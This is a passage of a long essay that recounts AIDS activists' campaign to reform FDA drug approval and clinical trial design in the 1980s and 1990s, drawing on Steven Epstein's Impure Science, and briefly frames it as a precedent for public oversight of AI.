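# AIDS Activism and Clinical Trial Reform in Steven Epstein's Impure Science as a Model for Public Oversight of AI

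## AIDS drug testing in the 1980s and the book that studied its critics

In the second half of the 1980s, Americans with AIDS and their supporters set out to change how the United States tests and approves drugs. Most had no scientific training. By the mid-1990s, activists sat as voting members on the federal committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, had loosened several rules for deadly diseases. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) traced how the activists achieved this.

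This history is relevant to AI oversight because people affected by AI are in roughly the position that AIDS patients were in with drug trials in 1985. AI companies largely decide for themselves how to test a system and when to release it, and the people who bear the consequences seldom have a part in either decision. Epstein writes about medicine and does not draw this parallel, but at least one later work applies his case to another technology. *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation* (Stubblefield, 2026) cites Epstein and presents the activists as a precedent for giving communities a say over small nuclear reactors.

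### How a drug reached the market

The rules that the activists attacked dated from 1962, when Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendment in response to the thalidomide scandal. Doctors had prescribed thalidomide widely in Europe before it turned out to cause birth defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval in the United States, but some 20,000 Americans had already taken it in loosely run company "experiments". *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) explains that before the amendment, a company could submit its safety data and start selling a drug unless the FDA objected. Afterward, the company had to wait for the agency's approval. It also had to prove that the drug worked, even though the complaints about thalidomide had been about its safety.

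The proof came from human trials in three phases. A small Phase I trial measured toxicity and looked for a workable dose. Phase II was larger and longer and tested whether the drug had the intended effect. Phase III was larger still and compared the drug with other treatments for the same condition. The FDA expected controlled trials, which assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo (a dummy pill). It consulted panels of outside experts before it ruled. Epstein says the whole process usually took six to eight years.

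Edgar and Rothman argue that the FDA's incentives all favoured caution. Kelsey received a presidential honour for withholding approval, but no official could expect a prize for approving a drug that later proved useful. An official who approved a harmful drug would face a public outcry, while the patients who died waiting for a good one were hard to identify and rarely made the news. Industry and some academics had complained since the 1970s of a "drug lag", citing an average approval time that had grown from a couple of years in 1960 to about ten. Defenders of the FDA disputed the claim. Edgar and Rothman note that even the critics argued in terms of costs and benefits, and none proposed that patients should choose for themselves among untested drugs.

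### Why patients would not wait

AIDS made that proposal thinkable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, reported that the disease killed half of patients within a year of diagnosis and nearly all within three. By its count, only 200 to 300 of the country's 10,000 known patients had received an experimental drug through a trial as of April 1986. Estimates of how long drug approval took ranged from three to seven years in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* to eight to ten years in The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*. Even the shortest estimate, three years, was as long as most patients could hope to live.

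John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, made the point with a calculation in May 1986. Deaths were doubling every year. If 100 people have died on the day a treatment is known to work, 400 will have died two years later, so a two-year delay accounts for 300 of the 400. James concluded that three quarters of all the deaths in the epidemic would have been preventable. The arithmetic is correct, but as Epstein observes, the conclusion depends on the words "known to work". James was writing about azidothymidine (AZT), and the evidence for it then came from nineteen patients treated for six weeks with no comparison group. The calculation also assumes that the treatment saves everyone who gets it, but AZT was not a cure.

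AZT was the only approved drug that acted against the virus itself. In the Phase II trial, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT, and the monitoring board stopped the trial early because it thought keeping anyone on placebo was unethical. The FDA approved the drug on 20 March 1987 without a Phase III trial, two years after the first laboratory tests against HIV, which showed that the agency could move fast when it wanted to. But about a fifth of the patients on AZT had needed blood transfusions, no one knew the drug's long-term effects, and the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, charged $8,000 to $10,000 a year for it.

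Patients who could not take AZT, could not afford it or did not trust it looked for other drugs. From early 1985 couriers carried ribavirin, an antiviral that cost two dollars a box in Mexican border pharmacies, past US customs. Others flew in dextran sulfate from Japan. Buyers clubs grew out of this traffic. They imported unapproved drugs, sold them near cost and passed on what their members had learned about them. By October 1987 there were ten in the United States, one in Vancouver and one in London. The clubs were of doubtful legality and offered no proof that their drugs worked, but they gave customers some protection from swindlers. The FDA mostly tolerated them. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, announced that patients could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use, a decision that stunned many researchers.

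The official route to experimental drugs outside a trial was much narrower. In 1987 the FDA set up Treatment IND ("investigational new drug") for patients with terminal illnesses. According to The Nation, the entry rules were so tight that only ninety people obtained one of the drugs it offered.

### Project Inform, ACT UP and the protest at the FDA

Martin Delaney, a San Francisco business consultant, was one of the people bringing ribavirin over the border. In October 1985 he announced the founding of Project Inform, a group that would study the drugs patients were already taking. Delaney had once joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers judged the drug too toxic and ended the trial, but he thought the cure was worth the damage. Because of that experience, he wanted patients, rather than doctors or regulators, to decide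 which risks were worth taking. Project Inform also worked with the buyers clubs, and a blog history of the San Francisco club (LSE, 2021) describes the club's part in Project Inform's underground trials.

The playwright Larry Kramer and others started the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, in New York in early 1987. Chapters soon followed in other American cities and then abroad. The New York chapter remained the strongest, with more than 150 people at its weekly meetings and a budget of $300,000 by the end of 1988. Most of its members did not have HIV, and they were not a cross-section of people with AIDS. In a survey of 413 New York members that Epstein cites, 80 per cent were men, 78 per cent were white and 35 per cent had done some postgraduate study.

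ACT UP was famous for street theatre, but its New York chapter also had a Treatment and Data Committee, whose members taught themselves how drug trials worked. Iris Long had been a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, but members from outside science were more typical. Mark Harrington had studied German critical theory and was writing scripts for a film company, and Jim Eigo came from the arts. Before the protest that made the group nationally known, Harrington and Eigo helped write an "FDA Action Handbook" of about thirty-five pages so that ordinary demonstrators could explain what they were objecting to.

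The protest took place on 11 October 1988 at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Epstein counts more than a thousand demonstrators and two hundred arrests. Other tallies differ: ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* gives about 1,500 people, and WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* has nearly 175 arrests. Protesters lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". They had five main demands:

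- Patients should have immediate access to any drug that had passed Phase I, which meant that it looked safe and might in theory work.
- Researchers should give up double-blind placebo trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the dummy pill, and use other designs.
- The FDA should refuse to tolerate trials that barred participants from taking medicine to prevent the infections that actually killed people with AIDS.
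- Trials should be open to everyone the epidemic affected, including women, people of colour, drug users and people with haemophilia.
- Medicaid and private insurers should pay for experimental treatments.

Two of these demands are about getting drugs and two are about how to run an experiment, and they can conflict. If anyone can have a drug after Phase I, it becomes harder to find volunteers for the trial that would show whether it works. Epstein describes this as a choice between "access" and "answers", and says activists, doctors and regulators all shifted their views over the decade. An FDA spokesman complained to The Nation that the same people who attacked the agency for releasing drugs slowly also attacked it for lax standards over AZT.

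Two weeks after the protest, activists met FDA officials. They set aside the protest's theatrical tactics and raised a few priorities instead of their full list of demands. David Barr, a lawyer in the New York chapter, recalled that the meeting went very differently because officials had seen the activists' strength at the protest and could also see that they knew the issues.

### An alliance with the deregulators

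Like the activists, the Heritage Foundation, the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page and parts of the Reagan White House wanted a weaker FDA. They had argued for years that the agency was stifling the drug industry and that Congress should repeal the 1962 amendment. AIDS gave them a far more sympathetic example than company profits. In *Red Tape for the Dying*, a Heritage report, Kazman (1988) compared the underground drug networks to resistance against totalitarian governments. *AIDS Treatment News* recommended the report to its readers.

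The two sides mostly pushed for similar changes separately, but sometimes they worked together openly. Reason's *Aiding AIDS Patients* describes a joint petition to the FDA from Project Inform and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank where Kazman was general counsel. The two groups asked the agency to let patients waive their right to sue over an experimental drug, and to let them buy, on prescription, drugs that were safe but of unproven benefit. The second request would have undone the main reform of 1962, the requirement that drugs be proven effective, for people with AIDS.

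This put liberal politicians in an awkward position. Henry Waxman, a Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on health, had many constituents with AIDS in West Hollywood. When he objected to the Treatment IND plan, the *Wall Street Journal* likened him to the troll under the bridge and said it looked forward to hearing him explain himself to those constituents. Consumer groups sided with him. Ted Weiss, another House Democrat, voiced their fear that the administration was using AIDS as cover to dismantle drug regulation, and that the public would end up taking dangerous drugs. Delaney, no admirer of Reagan, said that the liberals who wanted to be the activists' friends had become an obstacle. Barr later told Epstein that the New York activists worried about helping the deregulators, but not enough to stop.

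It is hard to tell how far the alliance shaped the results. Within days of the protest, the FDA announced that it could cut approval times for life-threatening illnesses by a third to a half, in some cases by dropping Phase III. WETA treats the announcement as a response to the demonstrators. The Nation, writing at the time, traced it to a deregulation task force under George Bush, then vice-president and weeks away from an election, and found that the plan mainly wrote down the procedure the FDA had already used for AZT. Both pressures probably played a part. ACT UP attacked the plan. Harrington wanted drug companies to be "more accountable to the public, not less", and doubted that the FDA had the staff to supervise trials more closely, as the plan required.

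People still argue over what ACT UP stood for. In *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* (2023), Gregg Gonsalves objects to groups that now invoke ACT UP's name to weaken the FDA further. He has some standing to object, having co-written a critique of federal AIDS research with Harrington in the early 1990s.

### Epstein's study

*Impure Science* grew out of Epstein's doctoral research at Berkeley. He read medical journals, national newspapers, the gay press, government documents and activists' newsletters, interviewed more than thirty researchers, activists and officials, and attended conferences and demonstrations. He compared records of the same moment, assuming that the *New York Times* and *Gay Community News* each had its own way of deciding whom to believe.

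The first half of the book describes how scientists came to agree that HIV causes AIDS, and how the Berkeley molecular biologist Peter Duesberg went on denying it. Duesberg was wrong, but Epstein follows a rule from the sociology of science and explains true and false beliefs with the same tools. The second half covers treatment from 1984 to 1995, where laypeople made much more headway. In Epstein's account, research into the cause of a disease belongs to the well-defended core of science, where activists could judge other people's claims but had little success advancing their own. A drug trial, however, needs hundreds of patients to enroll, take the drugs and follow the rules. Because researchers depended on them, patients had a claim to be heard.

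Epstein's central term is credibility, which he defines as the capacity to win support for a claim, to have it accepted as knowledge, and to pass for one of "the sort of people who can voice the truth". It can come from a degree, press coverage, or command of a technical vocabulary, and Epstein thinks it rests on both power and trust. This definition lets him ask how people without credentials come to count as experts, rather than take the line between experts and the public as given. He calls the activists who gained this standing "lay experts".

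The word "impure" in the title plays on the idea that science stays pure as long as outsiders leave it alone. By that standard AIDS research was impure, and the director of the National Institutes of Health said in 1989 that the days of "splendid isolation" were over. Epstein does not mean the word as an insult. He doubts that science is ever free of politics, and he doesn't think the activists were pure either. He admits to strong sympathy with them but says he is not interested in "cheerleading", because every party to the dispute changed its position and had to live with consequences it had not intended. He thinks that learning the experts' language changed the activists who learned it.

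Epstein acknowledges several of the book's limits. It deals almost entirely with the United States, concentrates on gay activists in New York and San Francisco, and covers drugs against HIV but says little about vaccines or treatments for the infections that come with AIDS. Reviewers added others. Issues in Science and Technology's *AIDS and Objectivity* found that Epstein sometimes writes of "the AIDS movement" and "mainstream science" as if each were a single body, and Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997) asked whom the activists represented. Epstein's account of treatment also stops in 1995, when protease inhibitors, the drugs that would soon transform the outlook for people with HIV, were still in trials.

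## How activists gained a say in the design of trials

After the 1988 protest, activists turned from the FDA to the research behind its decisions. Faster approval helped little when hardly any drugs were ready for it. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran most publicly funded AIDS trials through a network of research centres called the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG). To change those trials, activists had to convince the researchers who designed them.

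In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) identifies four tactics that got experts to listen to AIDS activists. The activists learned the language of medicine, spoke for the patients researchers needed for trials, combined moral arguments with methodological ones, and took sides in disputes experts were already having.

### Learning the language

When Mark Harrington joined ACT UP, most of what he knew about science came from his father's copies of *Scientific American*. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for ACT UP's members. Activists usually began by studying the protocol, or written plan, of a trial that was recruiting patients. They then learned how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced, and which companies and agencies were involved.

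Brenda Lein went to her first treatment meeting in San Francisco and could not follow the acronyms. Another member gave her a foot-high stack of papers about a single immune-system protein. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing and that she only had to learn the lingo. She later wore a Mohawk and seven earrings in one ear to meetings with researchers. Until she spoke, they took her for a street activist who knew nothing. Epstein argues that scientists' own norms obliged them to answer an argument on its merits once someone put it in their terms.

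The early results were uneven. Douglas Richman, a virologist in the ACTG, recalled that the talk Harrington gave at their first meeting on cytomegalovirus (CMV), an infection that can blind people with AIDS, was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. He also said that Harrington became a sophisticated and important contributor. Activists had attacked Richman as a powerful insider in AIDS research, so his praise is better evidence of how much they had learned than their own accounts are.

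### Speaking for the patients

Researchers needed patients to join their trials and follow the rules, but they tended to treat recruitment and compliance as management problems. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP/New York thought patients who broke the rules had never really accepted the trial. She helped produce a booklet, "Deciding to Enter an AIDS/HIV Drug Trial", which explained how trials worked and listed questions to ask before joining one. Work like this made activists intermediaries between researchers and volunteers, so researchers who wanted to fill their trials had reason to seek the activists' approval.

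Activists also warned that unhappy patients would ruin the data. In 1988 Martin Delaney of Project Inform told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that patients were bribing their way into trials and pooling their pills to reduce the risk of getting only a placebo. This certainly happened, but perhaps not often. Paul Volberding, who led a large AZT trial, said that researchers found very little sharing when they tested the blood of placebo patients for the drug. The activists' argument about recruitment was better supported.

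The activists' claim to speak for patients was also open to challenge. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who ran AIDS trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, an activist in the same city, later said that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. In Epstein's account, the claim worked because researchers believed it and because activists could also bring out hundreds or thousands of angry demonstrators.

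### Fairer trials and better evidence

In 1989 Robert Steinbrook, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, used NIAID documents to show who was enrolled in its trials. Black and Latino patients made up 42 per cent of American adults with AIDS but 20 per cent of ACTG participants. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28 and 11 per cent. Until 1986, trials had also routinely barred women of childbearing age, for fear of harming a fetus or being sued.

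Activists objected to testing drugs on uniform groups of patients for two reasons. A trial might be a patient's only chance of getting a promising drug, so it was unfair to shut whole groups out. And if researchers tested a drug mostly on white gay men, doctors could not be sure how it would work in everyone else. Researchers who preferred a uniform group had to answer each objection separately.

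Both arguments had weaknesses. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, pointed out that patients differ in countless ways, and that no one could assume race or sex would change a drug's effect. And not everyone saw a place in an experiment as a benefit. Many Black Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated in order to observe them.

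### The argument over clean data

The most technical dispute was older than AIDS activism. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" from "pragmatic" trials. A fastidious trial is designed to isolate the effect of the drug. It admits very similar patients and excludes other medicines, so that the result is easy to interpret. A pragmatic trial is designed to find out what doctors should prescribe, so it admits the kinds of patients doctors see in practice, complications included. John James explained the distinction to readers of *AIDS Treatment News* in 1988, and activists took the pragmatic side.

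Many AIDS researchers disagreed with the activists and defended their entry rules as the way to get "clean data". Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was losing his sight to CMV. He could not join a trial of a drug that might have helped because he had already tried a different one. Sutton said the rule punished people who treated their illness early. Shortly before he died, he said that "you only get to be a pure subject once." His roommate was going without treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later.

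Strict entry rules could also leave a trial without patients. In 1990 Jim Eigo told the Society for Clinical Trials about a New York site that was testing ddI, another antiviral drug. Researchers there had screened 150 people with AIDS and found 3 eligible. At that rate, they would have needed to screen 5,000 people to enroll 100. People with AIDS often took several medicines for their infections, so a rule against other medicines excluded many of the people who would use the drug if it worked. Eigo was describing a single site and arguing for change, but Volberding, who was not an activist, also said that well-designed trials often failed because too few people volunteered.

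The activists found allies among the government's statisticians. Susan Ellenberg, the chief biostatistician for the ACTG trials, went looking for ACT UP's critique of the programme at the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989. The men handing it out wore muscle shirts and earrings, and she was almost afraid to approach them. She disagreed with much of it, but wondered why NIAID wasn't already doing some of what ACT UP asked for. She took the critique back to a working group of statisticians and soon invited activists to the group's meetings.

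David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, argued that patients in a controlled trial could take other medicines without spoiling the comparison. Because the trial assigns patients at random, those who take other medicines should end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and researchers can still credit a difference in outcome to the drug being tested. By this reasoning, patients could take medicine to prevent pneumonia, or even join two trials at once. Byar also wanted to admit patients with abnormal laboratory results, because doctors would give them the drug once it was approved and needed to know whether they could tolerate it.

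Broad entry rules admit a mixed group of patients whose results vary more, so the trial may need more patients or more time. Volberding described the choice as a trade-off between an efficient trial and one whose findings apply to ordinary patients.

In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that adopted much of the activists' agenda. Byar and other statisticians called for more flexible entry rules and for patients' organisations to help plan trials. Thomas Merigan, an ACTG researcher at Stanford, wrote that every group in a trial should get care as good as the best available outside it, and that no participant should go without treatment for infections.

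The articles show that leading researchers had accepted these ideas, but they don't show how many trials followed them. Epstein notes that cancer trials already used many of these ideas, and that the statisticians had been making similar arguments for years. Byar said colleagues told him they already knew everything in his article, and he replied that there was plenty of evidence they weren't using it. The activists added pressure and knowledge of what patients would put up with.

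### What the activists learned

The statisticians changed the activists' minds as well, notably about placebos. In 1988 ACT UP had called placebos unethical for seriously ill patients, but Byar argued that using one was sometimes the quickest way to get a useful answer, and so was in patients' interest.

The obvious alternative was to give everyone the new drug and compare them with earlier patients who had gone without it. The FDA often accepted such comparisons, but they were poorly suited to AIDS because diagnosis and care were improving so fast. Patients treated in 1990 might survive longer than patients treated in 1986 even if the drug did nothing.

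By 1991 Eigo, who had once seen no need for placebos, accepted them for short trials that could settle an important question. According to Epstein, nearly all treatment activists came to accept placebos for conditions with no effective treatment. They remained critical, however. Eigo argued that patients would join a trial if every group in it, including the comparison group, helped to answer a question that mattered to them. Harrington complained that experts on method discussed how to answer questions but not who chose them.

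In 1989 Delaney ran a trial himself, when Project Inform tested Compound Q, a drug made from a Chinese cucumber, on forty-two people in three cities. The trial used no placebo and let participants take other medicines. Two participants went into comas, and the FDA investigated the trial but let it continue. Delaney defended the study as a "real-world laboratory", but in 1990 he admitted that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

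Some leading activists later moved close to the fastidious position because the existing drugs had disappointed them and they wanted hard data. Other activists accused them of falling for the prestige of science and losing touch with patients.

### Seats on the committees

Activists could advise researchers, but they had no vote on the ACTG committees, which met behind closed doors to decide which trials got federal money. Harrington argued that the researchers who dominated these committees favoured their own kind of work, which was large trials of drugs like AZT, and neglected treatments for the infections that killed patients.

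Members of ACT UP/New York's Treatment and Data Committee crashed an ACTG meeting in late 1989. Officials then offered to set up a Community Constituency Group, an advisory body with members from all the communities affected by AIDS. Activists wanted those members to sit and vote on the ACTG's own committees. Many researchers objected, and one asked how the ACTG could hold a serious scientific discussion with someone in the room who was devoted to an unproven remedy.

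On 21 May 1990 about a thousand demonstrators gathered at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They occupied the office of Daniel Hoth, who ran the ACTG, and police arrested eighty-two people. It was harder to win public support for this protest than for the one at the FDA. As James observed, people could easily picture the FDA keeping drugs from dying patients, but they had no way to judge a dispute over research priorities. The organisers also took care not to damage their relations with officials. Harrington recalled that Peter Staley, another New York activist, suggested dinner with NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, to warn him about the protest and assure him that the activists still wanted to talk.

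After activists had campaigned for a year, Fauci overruled the researchers. He opened all ACTG meetings and gave each of the group's twenty-two representatives a regular seat on a committee, including the executive committee. In return, he wanted activists to tone down their rhetoric. Fauci had said in 1989 that much of their criticism was valid, and he thought they could tell him what patients would accept. The protest may therefore have helped him overrule the researchers more than it changed his mind.

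### What it cost the movement

The activists' success created a new divide among them. Epstein describes it with terms from Gilbert Elbaz, whose study of ACT UP/New York distinguished "lay expert" activists from "lay lay" activists. The lay experts could argue with virologists, but most members could no longer follow the argument. Roland remarked that the activists who became experts were educated white men, with an occasional woman, much like the researchers they were fighting.

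These differences showed in the Community Constituency Group, where some members who had never seen a clinical trial now sat beside Harrington and Delaney. Activists from communities of colour wanted to discuss broader problems, such as how poor patients would pay for care. The established activists wanted to discuss only the science of trials and told the newcomers to catch up.

The worst clash was over ACTG 076, a planned trial to test whether AZT would keep pregnant women with HIV from passing the virus to their babies. At a committee meeting, members of ACT UP/New York's Women's Caucus, most of them white, attacked the trial as unethical and bad science. They objected, among other things, that it put the fetus ahead of the woman. Several African-American women helping to run the study denounced the protesters, and Black and Latino members of the Community Constituency Group called ACT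 UP racist.

The trial went ahead and showed in 1994 that AZT cut transmission by about two-thirds. Joubert's *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, an encyclopedia entry on Epstein's article, confirms that treatment in pregnancy significantly lowers the risk. This result rebuts the charge that the trial was not worth running, but not the complaint that researchers studied women with HIV mainly as a source of infection for others.

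ACT UP's San Francisco chapter split in 1990. Members who put getting drugs to patients first, mostly HIV-positive white gay men, broke away from those who also wanted to fight sexism, racism and inequality in health care. The New York chapter later split too. Its Women's Caucus had needed a sit-in to get a meeting with Hoth, while men from the Treatment and Data Committee met officials routinely. In December 1990, at the end of a tense federal conference on women and HIV, three of the women ran into committee members who were on their way to a social event with the same officials. Women activists then proposed a six-month halt to all meetings with the government. Harrington could not believe that people in ACT UP wanted to give up access they had demanded for years. The core of his committee soon left to form the Treatment Action Group, which was smaller and more exclusive. Its members still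 wrote for the gay press and the treatment newsletters, but they no longer had to answer to a weekly meeting of hundreds of people.

### Who counts as an expert

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) give reasons not to read this history as an argument for letting the public into technical decisions. They regard "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. In their view, people who have mastered a specialty through experience are experts without certificates, and they are found in small groups, not throughout the population. They also hold that scientists outside their own field have no more technical authority than other citizens. They accept that citizens have political rights in decisions that affect them, but they keep those rights separate from the technical judgement. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins says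 he was responding to analysts who had come to treat every contribution to a scientific debate as equally valid.

On this view, Harrington deserved his seat because of what he knew, and his success does not justify seating someone who knows nothing about trials. Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves made a similar point in 1992, when the Treatment Action Group turned to basic research on the virus. They wrote that activists' expertise in trials came from lived experience, and that most activists could not claim similar expertise in laboratory science.

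In *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*, the philosopher de Canson (2025) defends a stronger right for organised patients: to interfere in research whether or not scientists invite them. De Canson argues that scientists rely on some wrong assumptions when they interpret data. Patients who pool their experience know the disease well enough to notice some of these errors, and they have every reason to study the methods closely. Scientists tend to ignore these patients, so someone has to make sure that ignoring them has consequences. De Canson's main AIDS example is the ban on taking other medicines during a trial, which meant the trial could not show how a drug would work in patients who depended on those medicines.

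De Canson also doubts that learning researchers' language explains the activists' success. On this account, negotiators could explain what was wrong with a trial, but it took protesters outside to make researchers act. The campaign for committee seats fits this account well. The statisticians fit it less well, since Byar and Ellenberg could see the same errors without being organised patients, though they too had failed to get researchers to change.

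As a remedy, de Canson proposes that journals and funders use these patients as reviewers, with significant power to stop a paper or a trial. Only people who engage closely with the research, share its standards and speak for the whole patient community would qualify, which would exclude the general public and most anti-vaccine campaigners. De Canson thus agrees with Collins and Evans that being affected by a technology, or being a citizen, is not enough to qualify someone to judge technical questions.

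The AIDS case exposes difficulties with the proposal. Editors and funders would decide which patients qualify, so the institutions under criticism would choose their critics. Harrington's committee probably would not have passed the test of speaking for everyone with AIDS, and de Canson acknowledges that members of ACT UP complained about this at the time. De Canson also thinks patients are unlikely to press objections that go beyond their experience, yet activists campaigned against placebos for years before the statisticians persuaded them otherwise. Patients can also disagree among themselves. A reviewer from the Women's Caucus might have blocked ACTG 076, while one of the Black or Latino representatives who condemned the caucus's protest might have approved it.

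## Faster access and approval, and what later trials showed

Activists wanted better trials, but they also wanted access to drugs before the trials ended, and they won two ways to get it. Parallel track gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Accelerated approval let a company start selling a drug because it improved a laboratory measurement, on the condition that later trials confirmed a benefit to patients. Researchers kept testing the same drugs for years, and their results show how some of these early decisions turned out.

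### Parallel track

Ellen Cooper of the FDA warned in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that early access could slow or halt controlled trials. She sympathised with dying patients but thought research could help far more people than early access could.

Martin Delaney of Project Inform called it "morally offensive" to use the supply of a drug to push people into experiments, but the argument that persuaded researchers was about data. At the 1988 meeting where he described patients bribing their way into trials and pooling their pills, Delaney blamed this behavior on restricted access to drugs. If patients could get a drug elsewhere, he said, those who still volunteered would make better research subjects.

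Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, was at that meeting. In June 1989 he endorsed parallel track, which Jim Eigo and other New York activists had devised. Fauci told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to fill a trial. He later recalled that he had announced his support without waiting for agreement in Washington, planning to apologise afterward if he had to.

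The draft parallel track policy was stricter than the slogan "drugs into bodies" implied. According to Nichols (1991) in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, a company had to offer promising evidence that the drug worked and was reasonably safe. It also needed enough of the drug for both the trials and parallel track, and its Phase II trials had to start enrolling no later than parallel track did. Patients qualified only if they had no satisfactory approved treatment and could not join a trial, for instance because they were too sick or lived too far away. The government published the final policy on 15 April 1992, according to the FDA's page *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*.

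By then Bristol-Myers had already tried the idea with its antiviral drug ddI, opening an access programme in October 1989 that more than 9,000 patients eventually joined. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the Stanford researcher Thomas Merigan told a NIAID committee that enrolment in three ddI trials had dropped from between 40 and 60 patients a week to 11. A trial of a related drug, ddC, had recruited 3 of the 300 patients it needed. Merigan supported expanded access but thought that starting it so early had probably delayed the approval of both drugs.

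Daniel Hoth, who ran NIAID's AIDS programme, was not convinced. He said the ddI trials had filled as fast in their first six months as any AIDS trials ever had, and he attributed the recent slump to patients' growing acceptance of AZT at a lower dose. Fauci blamed the timing. The access programme had received ddI weeks before the trials did, and he said, "That is not a parallel track, that's a head start." We can't tell from the figures which of them was right about the slump. But researchers did finish the main ddI trial, so Cooper's worst fear did not come true.

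The programme was a poor source of evidence. In March 1990 newspapers reported that patients getting ddI through expanded access were dying at a much higher rate than patients in the trials. The company, the FDA and activists replied that these patients had been sicker to begin with. This was plausible, since being too sick for a trial was one way to qualify for expanded access. But the programme had no comparison group, so nobody could tell from it alone whether ddI was helping them.

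Parallel track also depended on companies giving their drugs away. In 1995 the three companies testing protease inhibitors had so little to spare that they held lotteries, which some 18,500 people entered for about 3,600 places. San Francisco activists had decided years earlier that free access was not enough. They wanted the FDA to approve drugs sooner, so that companies could earn money from them and insurers would cover them.

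### Approving a drug on a blood count

John James of *AIDS Treatment News* complained of "dinosaur trials", which took years because the FDA judged a drug by waiting for people in the comparison group to fall ill or die. Activists wanted the FDA to use a surrogate marker instead, a quick measurement that substitutes for the outcome that matters. The FDA already approved blood pressure drugs because they lowered blood pressure, without waiting to count strokes. For AIDS, the obvious candidate was the CD4 count, the number of helper T cells in the blood, which falls as HIV destroys them.

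Everyone agreed that patients with low CD4 counts were more likely to get sick and die. Susan Ellenberg, the NIAID statistician, pointed out that this did not make the count a good measure of whether a drug worked. A doctor can use the count to predict how an untreated patient will fare, but a drug might raise it without making the patient less likely to get sick or die. The extra cells might not work properly, the rise might not last, or the drug might do harm that doesn't show up in a blood count.

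Doctors had just seen a terrible example in heart medicine. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. The drugs did that, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that they also increased deaths.

In February 1991 the FDA asked its Antiviral Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, whether to rely on CD4 counts. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalyzed the original AZT trial and found that patients whose counts rose on the drug did better than those whose counts did not. But the rise explained only part of AZT's benefit. Delaney argued that this was good enough, and that trials measuring survival were no longer feasible because patients would not stay in them for two or three years. The committee unanimously endorsed CD4 counts as a marker for drugs of AZT's type.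 Cooper, who had resigned two months earlier, warned Delaney that he "could do [himself] more harm than good".

The FDA turned the idea into a general rule, which it proposed on 15 April 1992 and published in final form on 11 December, in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). It took effect on 11 January 1993. The plan that the FDA had announced after the 1988 protest let companies skip Phase III, but only for drugs that had already been shown to save lives or prevent irreversible harm. The 1992 rule let them sell a drug before anyone had shown that much. It works as follows:

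1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening illness and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
2. Controlled trials must show that it improves a surrogate marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and the company can start selling it.
4. The company must complete a confirmatory trial, which tests whether patients really benefit. The FDA expected this trial to be under way already in most cases.
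5. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual.

Activists had called their proposal "conditional approval". David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, told his staff to think of it that way but avoided the name, because insurers might refuse to pay for a drug that was only conditionally approved. In the published rule, the FDA said the essence of the policy was acceleration, "not the imposition of conditions".

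Paul Leber, who headed the FDA's division for neurological drugs, thought the rule broke the law. The 1962 amendment required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Informa's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* quotes his complaint that the rule relied instead on "the speculations of experts". The FDA answered that an effect on a marker could meet the legal standard if the agency judged it clinically meaningful, but did not dispute that this judgement could be wrong.

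### Two drugs before the committee

The committee considered ddI in July 1991, before the rule existed. With the FDA's permission, it looked at interim results from a trial in patients who had been on AZT for at least a year. CD4 counts had fallen in those who stayed on AZT and risen modestly in those who switched to ddI. The committee voted five to two for approval. Donald Abrams, the San Francisco AIDS doctor, later said his yes vote represented the doctors and patients of his city. Paul Meier, a statistician, also voted yes but worried that the FDA was "ratcheting down" a good standard.

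Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School voted no. She thought the decision would encourage other companies to seek approval with inadequate data. She also asked how researchers could persuade patients to stay in the ddI trial, where they might be assigned to AZT, once any doctor could prescribe ddI.

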